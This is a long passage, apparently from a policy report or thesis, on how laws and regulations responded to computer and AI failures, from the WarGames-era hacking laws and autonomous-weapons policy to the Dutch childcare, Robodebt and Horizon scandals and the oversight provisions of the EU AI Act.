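After seeing the clip and hearing from the teenager, Glickman's subcommittee found that the greatest threat remained the "personnel who are authorized to access" computers, despite the media's attention to hackers. In draft testimony, the FBI likewise reported that insiders had committed most of the computer crimes it had investigated. Donn Parker, a researcher at SRI International who had collected about 1,100 cases, gave the subcommittee examples that involved no hacker. One was an airliner crash that killed 257 people, which Parker blamed on negligent programming of a navigation computer.

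The 1984 law did cover some insiders, including government employees who misused their access to change or disclose information on a federal computer. In 1986 Congress narrowed that offense to outsiders. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986* (1986) explains that the committee didn't want government employees prosecuted for minor misuse of computers they were allowed to use. Insiders still broke the law if they took secret information or financial records, or committed fraud. Ten years later, in a report on a bill to amend the act, the committee called the exclusion of employees who abused their access a significant gap in the protection of private information.

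This meets the main test for narrow drafting, because a broader version was already in force. But the committee's explanation has nothing to do with *WarGames* or the 414s. Lawmakers had considered insiders before leaving many of them out, as they did with library records in the video privacy law.

The hearings also brought up the problem of careless security. The 414s got into Los Alamos with a password that was printed in the manufacturer's manual and that nobody had changed when the laboratory installed the system. Patrick told the subcommittee that changing such passwords would have made it virtually impossible to get in. Ware pointed out that most systems allowed unlimited guesses and suggested disconnecting a caller after three or five. He also asked whether the law should require sellers to provide safeguards. The subcommittee's recommendations included voluntary certification of security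 products, better training for government workers and a national commission to study the whole subject.

None of that fits easily into a criminal statute. Both hacking laws treated the intrusion as the offense, and neither required a manufacturer or a computer's owner to do anything about the neglected passwords that had made it easy. An unchanged password is also a typical gradual failure, since it can remain in a system for years before anyone exploits it.

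A dispute over NSDD-145 later led to some duties to prevent such neglect. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, objected to giving a secretive intelligence agency power over civilian computers. In October 1986 the committees created under NSDD-145 issued the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986), which extended the security effort to government information that was not secret. MEL Magazine's oral history wrongly states that privacy concerns kept the directive's main committee from forming.

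Congress responded with the Computer Security Act of 1987, which Reagan signed in January 1988. Kalat writes that the act left the NSA in control of military computers only. The National Bureau of Standards, part of the Commerce Department, became responsible for standards on most civilian government systems. The act also required federal agencies to write security plans for computers that held sensitive information and to train the people who used them.

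The training and planning that the 1987 act required had been among the subcommittee's recommendations in 1984, so the attention to hackers had not permanently displaced them. If the film did lead to NSDD-145, it may have helped them indirectly, because the dispute over that directive produced the act. But the requirements applied only to federal systems, so hospitals, banks and computer manufacturers could still leave a password set to "test".

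### The decision to launch

Neither the hacking laws nor the Computer Security Act dealt with the film's other failure, the military's decision to give a computer the power to launch missiles. The hacking laws punished people for what they did with computers, the Computer Security Act protected information, and NSDD-145 was about keeping out intruders and eavesdroppers. A military could have made the same decision without breaking any of these rules, provided that the computer was secure.

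This was so even though the subject was already known. While researching the script, Lasker and Parkes met General James Hartinger, the commander at NORAD, who liked their message about keeping people involved in launch decisions. Lasker recalls Hartinger complaining that the Defense Department kept pressing him to "get humans out of the loop" to save time. There was also a real case to cite. Exactly three years before the film opened, a faulty 46-cent part caused American warning systems to falsely report thousands of incoming Soviet missiles, as Tyler Rogoway notes in *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously*. The House Committee on Government Operations had examined such malfunctions at a May 1981 hearing, *Failures of the North American Air Defense Command's (NORAD) Attack Warning Systems* (1981). The committee's chairman was Jack Brooks, who later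 led the fight over NSDD-145.

Officials had some reason to see the launch problem as less urgent than computer break-ins. In 1983 teenagers really were getting into government computers, while the power to order a nuclear launch belonged to the president. The military had also long required two people to act together to launch a missile, a rule shown in the film's opening scene. Congress could fix a gap in the criminal code by adding a paragraph, but changing the launch arrangements was up to the president and the Pentagon.

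David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised the screenwriters, claims in the oral history that the government put more people in the loop after Reagan saw the film. He names no order or regulation, and the drafts of NSDD-145 contain no such provision.

In December 1987 Congress legislated on a related question. It prohibited federal agencies from developing command systems for Reagan's proposed missile shield if they could fire on missiles early in their flight without an "affirmative human decision". The law was part of the debate over the shield and concerned shooting down enemy missiles, not launching American ones.

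An explicit public policy on nuclear launch and automation took much longer. In October 2022, 39 years after *WarGames*, the Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress followed in the defense act of December 2024 with a statement of policy, which created no criminal offense. Under it, AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out the president's decision.

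## Killer robots, Frankenstein and Asimov since 2012

The Pentagon adopted rules on autonomy in weapons generally ten years before it committed to keeping a human in the loop for nuclear launch decisions. Accidents influenced those rules more than films did. Campaigners for a worldwide ban on "killer robots" took their slogan from science fiction and their legal strategy from the bans on landmines and blinding lasers. In 2017 the European Parliament opened a resolution on robots with a reference to Frankenstein's monster. Of the three efforts, only the Pentagon's has produced binding rules, which apply only to the US military.

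### The Patriot accidents and directive 3000.09

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained its crews to trust the software. The shootdowns were sudden failures, but automation bias probably contributed to them.

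Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, dated November 21, 2012, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for realistic testing, training and controls that operators can readily understand. Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive lists human error, poor interaction between people and machines, software faults, jamming and hacking among the possible causes of failure.

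The directive doesn't mention any accident. But Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted it, later used the Patriot shootdowns in his book *Army of None* to show how crews come to defer to a machine, and the directive's rules on training and controls address that problem. The shootdowns may have influenced those rules, though engineers would recommend testing and training for almost any weapon. The case suggests that a vivid accident need not lead to a narrow rule, at least when investigators have already examined the habits behind it.

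The campaign against killer robots came too late to affect the directive's contents. Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, its first major report on the subject, only two days before the Pentagon issued the directive. The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. The revision kept the standard of human judgment, created a working group to support the senior reviews, and added references to the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI.

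The directive defines an autonomous weapon as any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2020), the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer trace how the campaign and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) adopted this concept. Countries at the UN talks also converged on it, after earlier discussions about machine cognition and free will.

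The definition is practical, but it does not cover cases where human oversight has eroded. If an operator approves every target, the weapon falls outside the definition, even if the operator spends only a few seconds on each target and never rejects one. The directive partly avoids this problem because it also applies to semi-autonomous weapons, but a treaty that relied on the definition alone would still have it.

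### What campaigners took from lasers and landmines

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in 2013. Since 2014 its main forum has been the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. Human Rights Watch's *growing international movement against killer robots* (2017) called fully autonomous weapons the "number one future threat to civilians". Rosert and Sauer compare the campaign with two encouraging precedents.

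| | Blinding lasers | Anti-personnel landmines | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical injury | Permanent blindness | Lost limbs | None specific to the weapon |
| Main legal objection | Unnecessary suffering | Harm to civilians | Harm to civilians |
| Easy to recognize | Yes | Yes | No, since almost any weapon could be made autonomous |
| Forum for the ban | CCW, by consensus | Separate talks, where a two-thirds vote was possible | CCW, by consensus |
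| Result | Ban in 1995 | Ban in 1997 | No ban by December 2026 |

Diplomats first discussed blinding lasers in the 1970s, when they grouped them with other "future weapons". That made the lasers seem less urgent than napalm, which had already done terrible damage. In the second, more successful attempt, the ICRC held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991, and supporters of a ban emphasized an injury everyone could imagine.

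The resulting protocol was drafted narrowly. France and Germany wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of warfare, but the United States and Britain wanted to cover only weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, leaving out accidental injuries. The American position prevailed in a closed meeting. Both sides had the same blinded soldier in mind, so the reference case cannot explain why the narrower version won.

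Landmines were harder to stigmatize because armies had used them for decades and considered them defensive. Campaigners collected data from field hospitals and published photographs of victims. They also compared mines to weapons of mass destruction and presented civilians as the most likely victims, despite data to the contrary. When the CCW agreed only to restrictions, campaigners helped start separate negotiations that led to the Ottawa treaty of 1997.

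### Rosert and Sauer's objection

According to Rosert and Sauer, the campaign against killer robots copied this approach too closely. Its central argument was that machines could not tell civilians from combatants, which would make the weapons indiscriminate and therefore unlawful, like landmines. But that argument depends on a technical weakness that engineers may fix. As Rosert and Sauer point out in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, it implies that the weapons become acceptable once they can tell the two apart.

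Autonomous weapons also lack the features that made the earlier campaigns effective. When Rosert and Sauer wrote, there were no photographs of victims, and an autonomous drone can look exactly like a remotely operated one. Autonomy is a function that a military can add to a weapon, use for some tasks and increase by degrees, so it is hard to say where the prohibited kind begins.

The name "killer robots" attracted press coverage, usually with a picture of the Terminator. But it also helped opponents dismiss the talks as speculation about weapons that did not yet exist, much as the "future weapons" label had held back the ban on blinding lasers.

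Rosert and Sauer would base the case on human dignity, because they argue that a machine deciding to kill treats a person as an object, however accurate it is. They would also replace the proposed ban with a duty to keep weapons under human control, and would press for majority voting in the CCW. The choice of argument affects which failure modes a treaty would cover. A rule against indiscriminate weapons covers sudden failures, such as an attack on a market, while a duty of human control could also cover gradual ones, such as officers at a headquarters no longer questioning the targets a machine recommends.

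The best-known film in the debate fits the dignity argument better than the campaign's main argument. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, made the short film *Slaughterbots* with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and campaigners showed it at an event during the UN talks in November 2017. In the film, tiny drones recognize people's faces and kill selected politicians and students. The drones tell people apart reliably, and they are frightening because somebody can choose thousands of victims and stay anonymous.

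One reply to Rosert and Sauer is that the other objections were raised from the start. The UN expert Christof Heyns warned in 2013 that there might be nobody legally accountable for the weapons' actions. He added, in a passage quoted in Lawfare's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, that robots "should not have the power of life and death over human beings". Rosert and Sauer also acknowledge the ethical objection, so the disagreement is mainly about emphasis.

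A stronger reply is that powerful countries want these weapons. Supporters expect them to need fewer personnel, hit targets more precisely and react faster than any human operator. Landmine campaigners could cite studies showing that mines had little effect on the outcome of wars. A better argument about dignity would not give opponents of autonomous weapons similar evidence that the weapons have little military value.

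The campaign also stayed in the CCW longer than its models had. According to World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’*, the landmine and cluster munition campaigns each left after one failed attempt there, while this one stayed for two conference cycles over ten years, partly because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

### The UN talks in November 2026

The CCW's latest review conference ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026, without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. An expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 working on an "instrument", and countries will decide afterward whether it should be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called on countries to conclude a legally binding agreement by 2026.

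Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed a binding protocol. The campaign counted 98 states that supported negotiating binding rules or were open to it. In May 2020 it had counted 30 in favor of its proposed ban, though the two figures measure different things. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already covered the weapons. Because the 128 parties decided by consensus, either country could block the proposal.

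*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft's wording changed during the last night of talks. Løvold works for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but the account is specific. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

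In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called the result a "significant achievement" but also a glass half full or half empty. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate.

The result supports Rosert and Sauer's advice about majority voting more than their advice about framing. By 2026 the ICRC was asking for rules that preserve "meaningful human control", which is close to the duty Rosert and Sauer had recommended, and the conference failed anyway. Opponents also didn't need to mock the idea of killer robots, since the arguments Jurist reports from the United States and Russia concerned existing law, procedure and the case for voluntary norms.

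### Frankenstein in the European Parliament

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) begins with Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and the robot of Karel Čapek, the Czech writer who introduced the word. They appear in a recital, an introductory clause that explains a text without creating duties. The recital says only that people have long fantasized about building intelligent machines, without using the stories to show what might go wrong.

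A later recital deals with Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics, under which a robot may not harm people, must obey human orders unless that would cause harm, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two laws. The Parliament noted that these laws cannot be converted into machine code and should be understood as applying to the people who design, produce and operate robots.

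Most of the Parliament's proposals came from ordinary sources, although SCL's *A Call to Regulate Frankenstein* (2017) joked that it was hard to tell whether the 19th or the 21st century had inspired the legislators. The Parliament wanted the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider compulsory insurance like that for cars, with a compensation fund for damage that no insurance covered. It also suggested a register of advanced robots, an EU agency for robotics and AI, and a "black box" to record each machine's operations and the logic behind its decisions.

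The emphasis on liability also came from the committee responsible, and a committee on employment might have started with a different problem. The European Parliament's *European civil law rules in robotics* explains that the Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group in 2015 mainly to draw up civil law rules, so the group had its subject before it presented a draft in May 2016. The problem it identified was a sudden failure, in which a learning robot might injure someone without any person being clearly at fault.

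The best-known proposal was to make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". It was one of six options that the Parliament asked the Commission to study, and it was meant for "the long run". In the same resolution, the Parliament said that, for now, responsibility must lie with a human. If the idea has a model, it is more likely the company, which can own property and be sued, than Frankenstein's monster.

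The resolution also covered harms other than accidents. It warned that people might become emotionally attached to robots and that robots could dehumanize care for the elderly. It called for humans to control intelligent machines at all times, and for surgeons to receive special training and keep the final decision on treatment. The adopted text still asked the Commission to monitor job losses and warned that robotics could concentrate wealth among a minority, so JD Supra overstates the change when it reports that the majority rejected the lead author's concerns about the effect on the workforce.

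None of this was binding. In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and other fields signed an open letter against the proposal for electronic persons, arguing, among other things, that it was based on a view of robots' abilities distorted by science fiction. An expert group appointed by the Commission concluded in 2019 that liability law did not require legal personality for machines, and in 2020 the Parliament itself agreed.

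The Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 after countries failed to agree. Compulsory insurance and the compensation fund never became EU law. The EU AI Act of 2024 did adopt versions of the logs and register for certain systems. The revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 took a more conventional approach to liability. It makes clear that software counts as a product, and it applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It replaces the 1985 directive that the Parliament had found inadequate for robots that learn.

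### Testing whether science fiction changes opinions

The experts' letter made a common complaint about AI policy, which a law review article develops more fully. The article argues that decades of stories about murderous machines encourage audiences to see AI in a negative light, and links this negative view to proposals for a pause in AI development, a legal moratorium and a licensing agency. According to the article, a moratorium might be hard to lift because people tend to prefer the status quo, and licensing could hold back innovation. It concludes that officials should account for the distorting influence of science fiction before they decide.

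That argument holds that films shape attitudes and that attitudes shape policy. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested the first claim in a survey experiment on autonomous weapons, which they summarize in Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half answered these questions before giving their views on autonomous weapons, and half afterward. They also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made a difference.

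Neither the label nor the earlier reminder of science fiction had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, and this link was stronger when the questions about films came first. An earlier survey analysis by Carpenter had likewise found that the campaign's name didn't change support for a ban. Few respondents mentioned science fiction when explaining their fears in their own words. They gave mainly ethical and practical reasons.

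The findings weaken the claim that campaigners frightened the public with a scary name, but they don't rule out a small effect. The result for science fiction fans is harder to interpret because the researchers could randomize the order of the questions but not how many films people had watched. People who already worry about machines may watch more films about them. A short reminder also cannot measure how a lifetime of such stories has affected everyone, including people who have never seen *The Terminator*.

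The evidence for the second step is even weaker. A survey of the public reveals little about an individual official, and Reagan's question after *WarGames* shows that one well-placed viewer can matter more than a thousand respondents. But officials can also discount what they have seen. In *Lawmakers*, a 2017 NPR interview, Representatives John Delaney and Pete Olson, who had just founded a congressional AI caucus, warned against judging the technology by films. Their main proposal at the time was a federal advisory committee.

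Dismissing a film scenario can also lead officials to overlook a risk. Delaney mentioned *Terminator* and drones that might kill 10,000 people in 30 seconds, then said there would be "a thousand opportunities for human intervention" before anything like that happened. That is reassuring only if people are still able and willing to intervene, which oversight erosion puts in doubt.

### How far fiction got

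Of the texts adopted since 2012, the one that cites fiction most openly had no legal force. The Commission's experts rejected electronic personhood, the proposal that critics most associated with science fiction. Directive 3000.09, which is binding on the US military, cites no fiction and was most likely influenced by real accidents. *Slaughterbots* and the killer robot slogan drew attention to the UN talks, but there is no treaty yet that they could have influenced.

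*WarGames* came closer than the Geneva campaign to producing a binding text because Reagan could sign a directive himself and officials already had a policy in mind. The campaign also had a proposal ready, but it needed the agreement of 128 governments, including two that did not want to restrict their future choices.

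## Benefit and accounting scandals as cases of failed oversight

Investigators of the Patriot shootdowns worked back from the accidents and found that crews had learned to trust the software. In the Netherlands, Australia and Britain, public bodies relied for years on computer systems that wrongly marked people as debtors or cheats, and there was no accident to investigate. All three scandals still led to new rules, so regulation does not depend on a sudden failure, but some of those rules compensated the victims without fixing what had gone wrong.

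| | Dutch childcare benefits | Robodebt, Australia | Horizon, Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Risk scores for benefit applications, 2013–2020 | Averaged yearly income compared with benefit records, from 2015 | Accounting software for post office branches, from 1999 |
| How checking failed | Reviewers did not know why the model had flagged a family | Staff stopped confirming wages with employers | Investigators and courts trusted the software over the people using it |
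| People harmed | Roughly 40,000 parents | About 433,000 people | More than 900 convicted, and many others who repaid false shortfalls |
| Years until officials conceded | About 6 | About 4 | About 20 |
| Main rules that followed | Rights assessments for public algorithms, later Article 27 of the EU AI Act | Refunds and an end to debts based only on averaging | A 2024 act that overturned convictions |

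### How the checks failed

The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to estimate the risk of error or fraud in childcare benefit applications. Officials reviewed the riskiest applications by hand, but nobody told them why the model had flagged a family, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The model counted nationality as a risk factor. In December 2021 the Dutch data protection agency fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its handling of data on dual nationality. A news article about the fine was later filed as testimony with the Maryland General Assembly, so the affair has become a reference case in at least one American state.

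The model caused only part of the harm, so calling this an algorithm scandal leaves out much of what made it ruinous. Fraud teams stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency. Officials also read the law as requiring parents to repay a full year's benefits over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution, and the highest administrative court accepted that reading until October 2019.

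Robodebt calculated debts by averaging income, without machine learning. The program took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then claimed benefits and correctly reported no income. Averaging assigned the student A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 without work, so the student appeared to have undeclared earnings. Staff had previously asked employers for the real figures. Under Robodebt, recipients had to provide them, often by finding payslips from years earlier, and the program used the average if they did not reply. In 2021 a federal judge put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion.

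In 1999, the Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its British branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the subpostmasters who ran the branches had to make up the money. The Post Office, which could bring its own prosecutions, charged many of them with theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). In December 2019, a High Court judge concluded that errors in Horizon could have produced such shortfalls (*The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, Bentham's Gaze).

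Lawyers had warned all three organizations. In 2014, lawyers at Australia's social services department advised that averaging would need new legislation. A barrister told the Post Office in 2013 that its main expert witness had failed to disclose known bugs. In 2017, a legal adviser at the Dutch tax authority wrote that the authority had wronged parents and should compensate them. Automation bias may explain why a reviewer or a magistrate trusted the computer, but not why an organization carried on after its own lawyers had objected. That failure is closer to oversight erosion.

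Publicity did not stop these failures quickly either. The nickname "Robodebt" and the hashtag #NotMyDebt spread within months of the program's full launch in 2016. By early 2017 there were thousands of identifiable victims, but the failure continued until November 2019, when the government conceded a court case. In 2023, a royal commission recommended that Australia create a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. A more modest rule, which takes effect on December 10, 2026, requires organizations covered by the Privacy Act to disclose certain automated decisions in their privacy policies, but it doesn't require anyone to check those decisions. Robodebt was only part of the reason for this rule, which also came out of a separate review of privacy law.

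### Horizon before and after the television drama

Horizon is close to a natural experiment on the effect of vividness, because the main facts were public long before the government acted. Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009. Independent investigators reported problems in 2013, the BBC broadcast an investigation in 2015, and the High Court ruled in 2019. Then ITV aired the drama *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* over four nights from January 1, 2024. On January 10, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak promised a law to clear the convicted subpostmasters, and the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act received royal assent on May 24.

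Several other things had changed by then. The Court of Appeal had overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, which gave Parliament a legal basis for clearing the rest. A public inquiry had been hearing victims since 2022, and ministers had introduced a compensation bill in November 2023. A month before the broadcast, the government's advisory board on compensation had recommended overturning all the convictions. An election was also due within about a year. The drama therefore probably explains how quickly the act passed, and perhaps why the government was willing to have Parliament overturn court verdicts in bulk, but the remedy had been proposed before the drama aired.

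The act also applied only to cases involving one computer system and certain prosecutors. It left out about 100 subpostmasters whom the Department for Work and Pensions had prosecuted for benefit fraud, and whose cases the department had still not finished reviewing in July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

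It also left out users of Capture, the faulty accounting program that some branches used before Horizon. They had suffered much the same failure, but the drama was about Horizon. Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who has campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords in March 2026 that there were probably fewer than 30 Capture cases. The first was on its way to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing it, according to Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

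### The presumption that computers work

The 2024 act left in place the rule of evidence that had helped convict the subpostmasters. Until 1999, anyone who relied on computer evidence in a criminal case in England and Wales had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, had concluded in 1997 that this requirement "serves no useful purpose", as the Law Gazette reports. It reasoned that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or come from data entry mistakes, but many of Horizon's errors were neither. Parliament repealed the requirement the year the Post Office began installing Horizon, and Computer Weekly found that the Post Office had supported the change.

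Courts now presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. A defendant can in principle supply that evidence, but a subpostmaster would have needed error logs held by the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* mentions revelations that the courts service had covered up a bug in its own software that caused evidence to be lost, overwritten or appear lost.

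Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, proposed removing the presumption in April 2024, while the bill to clear the subpostmasters was still before Parliament. When the House debated another attempt that December, the responsible minister was a Labour peer who had supported her amendment. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, remarked on "the perils of moving from opposition to government" (Hansard, 2024). In March 2026 Lord Keen, speaking for the Conservatives, now in opposition, said the need to remove the presumption was clear, according to Hansard.

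In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the question in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). In February 2026 several peers proposed restoring a requirement to prove that the computer worked. In March they proposed a milder version, which would have let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it or could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Baroness Chakrabarti, who led the effort, withdrew the amendment after the minister offered to address the problem through court procedure rules instead, according to Hansard.

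The main argument for caution is the volume of computer evidence. Prosecutors use it in cases ranging from complex fraud to driving offenses, and proving that every device worked could overwhelm the courts. Members of the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring such proof in every case (*1 May 2026 minutes*, 2026). But the March amendment would not have required it for unchallenged evidence. Arbuthnot also read out the minister's own account of stricter rules in France, Germany and India, where the criminal justice systems continue to function.

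In May, the committee approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers. The draft rules concern hearsay and compliance with existing conditions for admitting evidence, including a condition that information people supply to a computer must be accurate. That would help when someone has typed in the wrong figure, but Horizon's central problem was software that could turn correct entries into a false shortfall. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), made in June, do not change the part on hearsay.

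The presumption was therefore still in place in mid-2026, and the government's chosen route would keep it even if the draft rules take effect. Horizon's victims got an act of Parliament less than five months after the drama, but two years of attempts to remove the presumption, which makes a similar injustice easier, have failed. Congress's COVID-19 laws similarly paid for relief without trying to prevent another such crisis.

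### What European politicians took from the Dutch affair

The Dutch affair had more influence on AI law than the other two, partly because of its timing. The Dutch government resigned over it in January 2021, and the European Commission proposed the AI Act three months later. Members of the European Parliament were therefore negotiating the law while the scandal was still recent.

Officials did not all see the same problem in the Dutch childcare benefit scandal. In the European Parliament's *The Dutch childcare benefit scandal, institutional racism and algorithms*, a group of MEPs from several parties described it as a case of racism, in which the tax authority had treated foreign-sounding names and dual nationality as signs of possible fraud. In an October 2022 debate, the Commission stressed the misuse of personal data and promised to keep monitoring the affair (European Parliament, 2022).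 Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch minister for digital affairs, wanted a person to review every government decision based on AI.

Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's top digital official, called the scandal exactly what every government should fear. But she also hoped the AI Act would create enough trust to open the large public sector market to AI, according to an article preserved in the AI Incident Database. The scandal could evidently support both stricter rules and wider use of AI.

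The lesson that most clearly reached the law came from two Dutch politicians. Renske Leijten, a member of parliament who had helped expose the affair, objected that the proposed AI Act put most duties on companies, when the government had been the culprit. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green MEP on the negotiating team, warned that the draft would not protect people from a similar scandal, and wanted those who use high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights and publish the results in an EU register. Their comments appear in *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe over risks of using algorithms*, a 2022 Politico article that the group Against Child Trafficking reposted.

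A model for such an assessment already existed in the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment, a manual that researchers at Utrecht University had helped develop. It takes an organization through the decisions involved in adopting an algorithm. Utrecht University's *Utrecht Data School was invited to the European Parliament* describes how Van Sparrentak invited two of the researchers to present the manual there during the negotiations.

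### Article 27 and the rights assessment

Under Article 27 of the EU AI Act, certain organizations must assess how a high-risk AI system will affect fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, and how it could harm them. They must also explain who will oversee the system and what happens if things go wrong, including how people can complain. The organization must then notify the national regulator, and public authorities must enter a summary in the EU database. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) traces the origins of this duty and proposes a template for carrying it out.

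The Commission's 2021 proposal had nothing like Article 27, which the Parliament added in June 2023. Its addition is good evidence that a vivid case can lead lawmakers to address a gradual failure. The affair attached a name and tens of thousands of victims to a slow breakdown in checking, and the government's resignation provided a date. The official who cited the affair named the problem, proposed a remedy and brought in people who had built one. The affair also helps explain why the remedy applied to users of AI systems, although most of the law dealt with their makers.

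The evidence is not conclusive. Researchers and human rights groups had been asking for such assessments before van Sparrentak took up the idea, and other MEPs had their own reasons to vote for it, so the Parliament might have adopted something similar without the Dutch affair. Later accounts can also overstate the link. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (2025) cites the affair when explaining why the AI Act protects fundamental rights, but much of that protection was already in the Commission's proposal, which listed systems used to grant, reduce or reclaim public benefits as high-risk.

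The Parliament's version applied to almost all users of the high-risk systems on the act's list of sensitive uses. The final text is narrower. According to CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), it covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or certain kinds of insurance. An ordinary employer that screens job applicants with AI does not have to do the assessment. The final scope therefore fits the Dutch affair more closely than the Parliament's did, but resistance to new burdens on business is a likelier reason for the narrowing than the affair itself.

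The assessment also depends on the organization that carries it out. A benefits office must update the assessment when it decides that something relevant has changed, such as how closely staff check the results. If checking declines slowly, the people responsible for noticing the decline may be the same people who have stopped checking. A regulator will receive the assessment, but Article 27 does not require the regulator's approval before the office starts using the system.

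### Automation bias in Article 14

Article 14 deals with human oversight more directly. It requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar. The article therefore covers both systems that need to be switched off and reviewers who have stopped questioning them.

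The article names the second danger, automation bias, and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of a possible tendency toward "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. A separate article requires organizations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together these provisions address the situation of the Dutch reviewers, who could not have interpreted a score that came without reasons. Awareness alone may not be enough, since research is mixed on whether human overseers catch a system's errors.

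The wording was already in the Commission's April 2021 proposal in nearly identical form, so it did not come from the MEPs who cited the Dutch affair. Two years before the proposal, the Commission's expert group on AI published ethics guidelines with a checklist in which it asked developers how they would prevent overreliance. Psychologists studying cockpit automation had used the term in the 1990s for pilots who followed a computer's advice despite signs that it was wrong.

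The Dutch affair was in the news while the Commission was finishing its draft, so it may have made the clause on automation bias easier to defend. But the idea reached the law mainly through expert committees, and it would probably be there without the affair. Automation bias is a counterexample to the claim that regulators address gradual failures only after a scandal. Experts had already given the problem a short name and a definition that a drafter could copy, which also helped.

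Neither article would necessarily cover a repeat of Robodebt or Horizon. The AI Act applies to systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its introductory clauses exclude software that only follows rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging was simple arithmetic and Horizon was conventional accounting software, so both would probably fall outside the law, even though people trusted them much as they trusted the Dutch model. An agency could therefore avoid Article 27 by using a simpler program that only follows written rules.

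### The product-safety model

The AI Act is designed partly around fundamental rights, but its basic structure comes from EU product safety law, which governs goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. A manufacturer identifies the risks, tests the product, documents the results and attaches the CE mark before selling it. Authorities can inspect products and order unsafe ones off the market. Under the AI Act, companies that make high-risk systems must do much the same and also meet requirements for training data, record-keeping and human oversight. General-purpose models have separate rules, with a code of practice to help companies follow them.

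Product testing works well when the danger is in the product. A laboratory can test whether a toaster overheats, and the same toaster will be about as safe in any kitchen. Testing might well have found some of Horizon's bugs, but it would not have stopped the Post Office from prosecuting people after learning about the bugs. A test of the Dutch model would not have revealed that a high score could lead to a demand for a full year's benefits, because that rule was part of the tax authority's practice, not the software.

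Technical standards have a similar limit. They can specify how to measure a model's error rate, but a standard for how many families an agency may wrongly accuse is much harder to write. A company that follows the official standards will still get a "presumption of conformity", so authorities will presume that its system meets the legal requirements those standards cover. The company has to earn that presumption, so it is better than the British one about computers. But both disadvantage people who suspect that a system is wrong and have little access to how it works.

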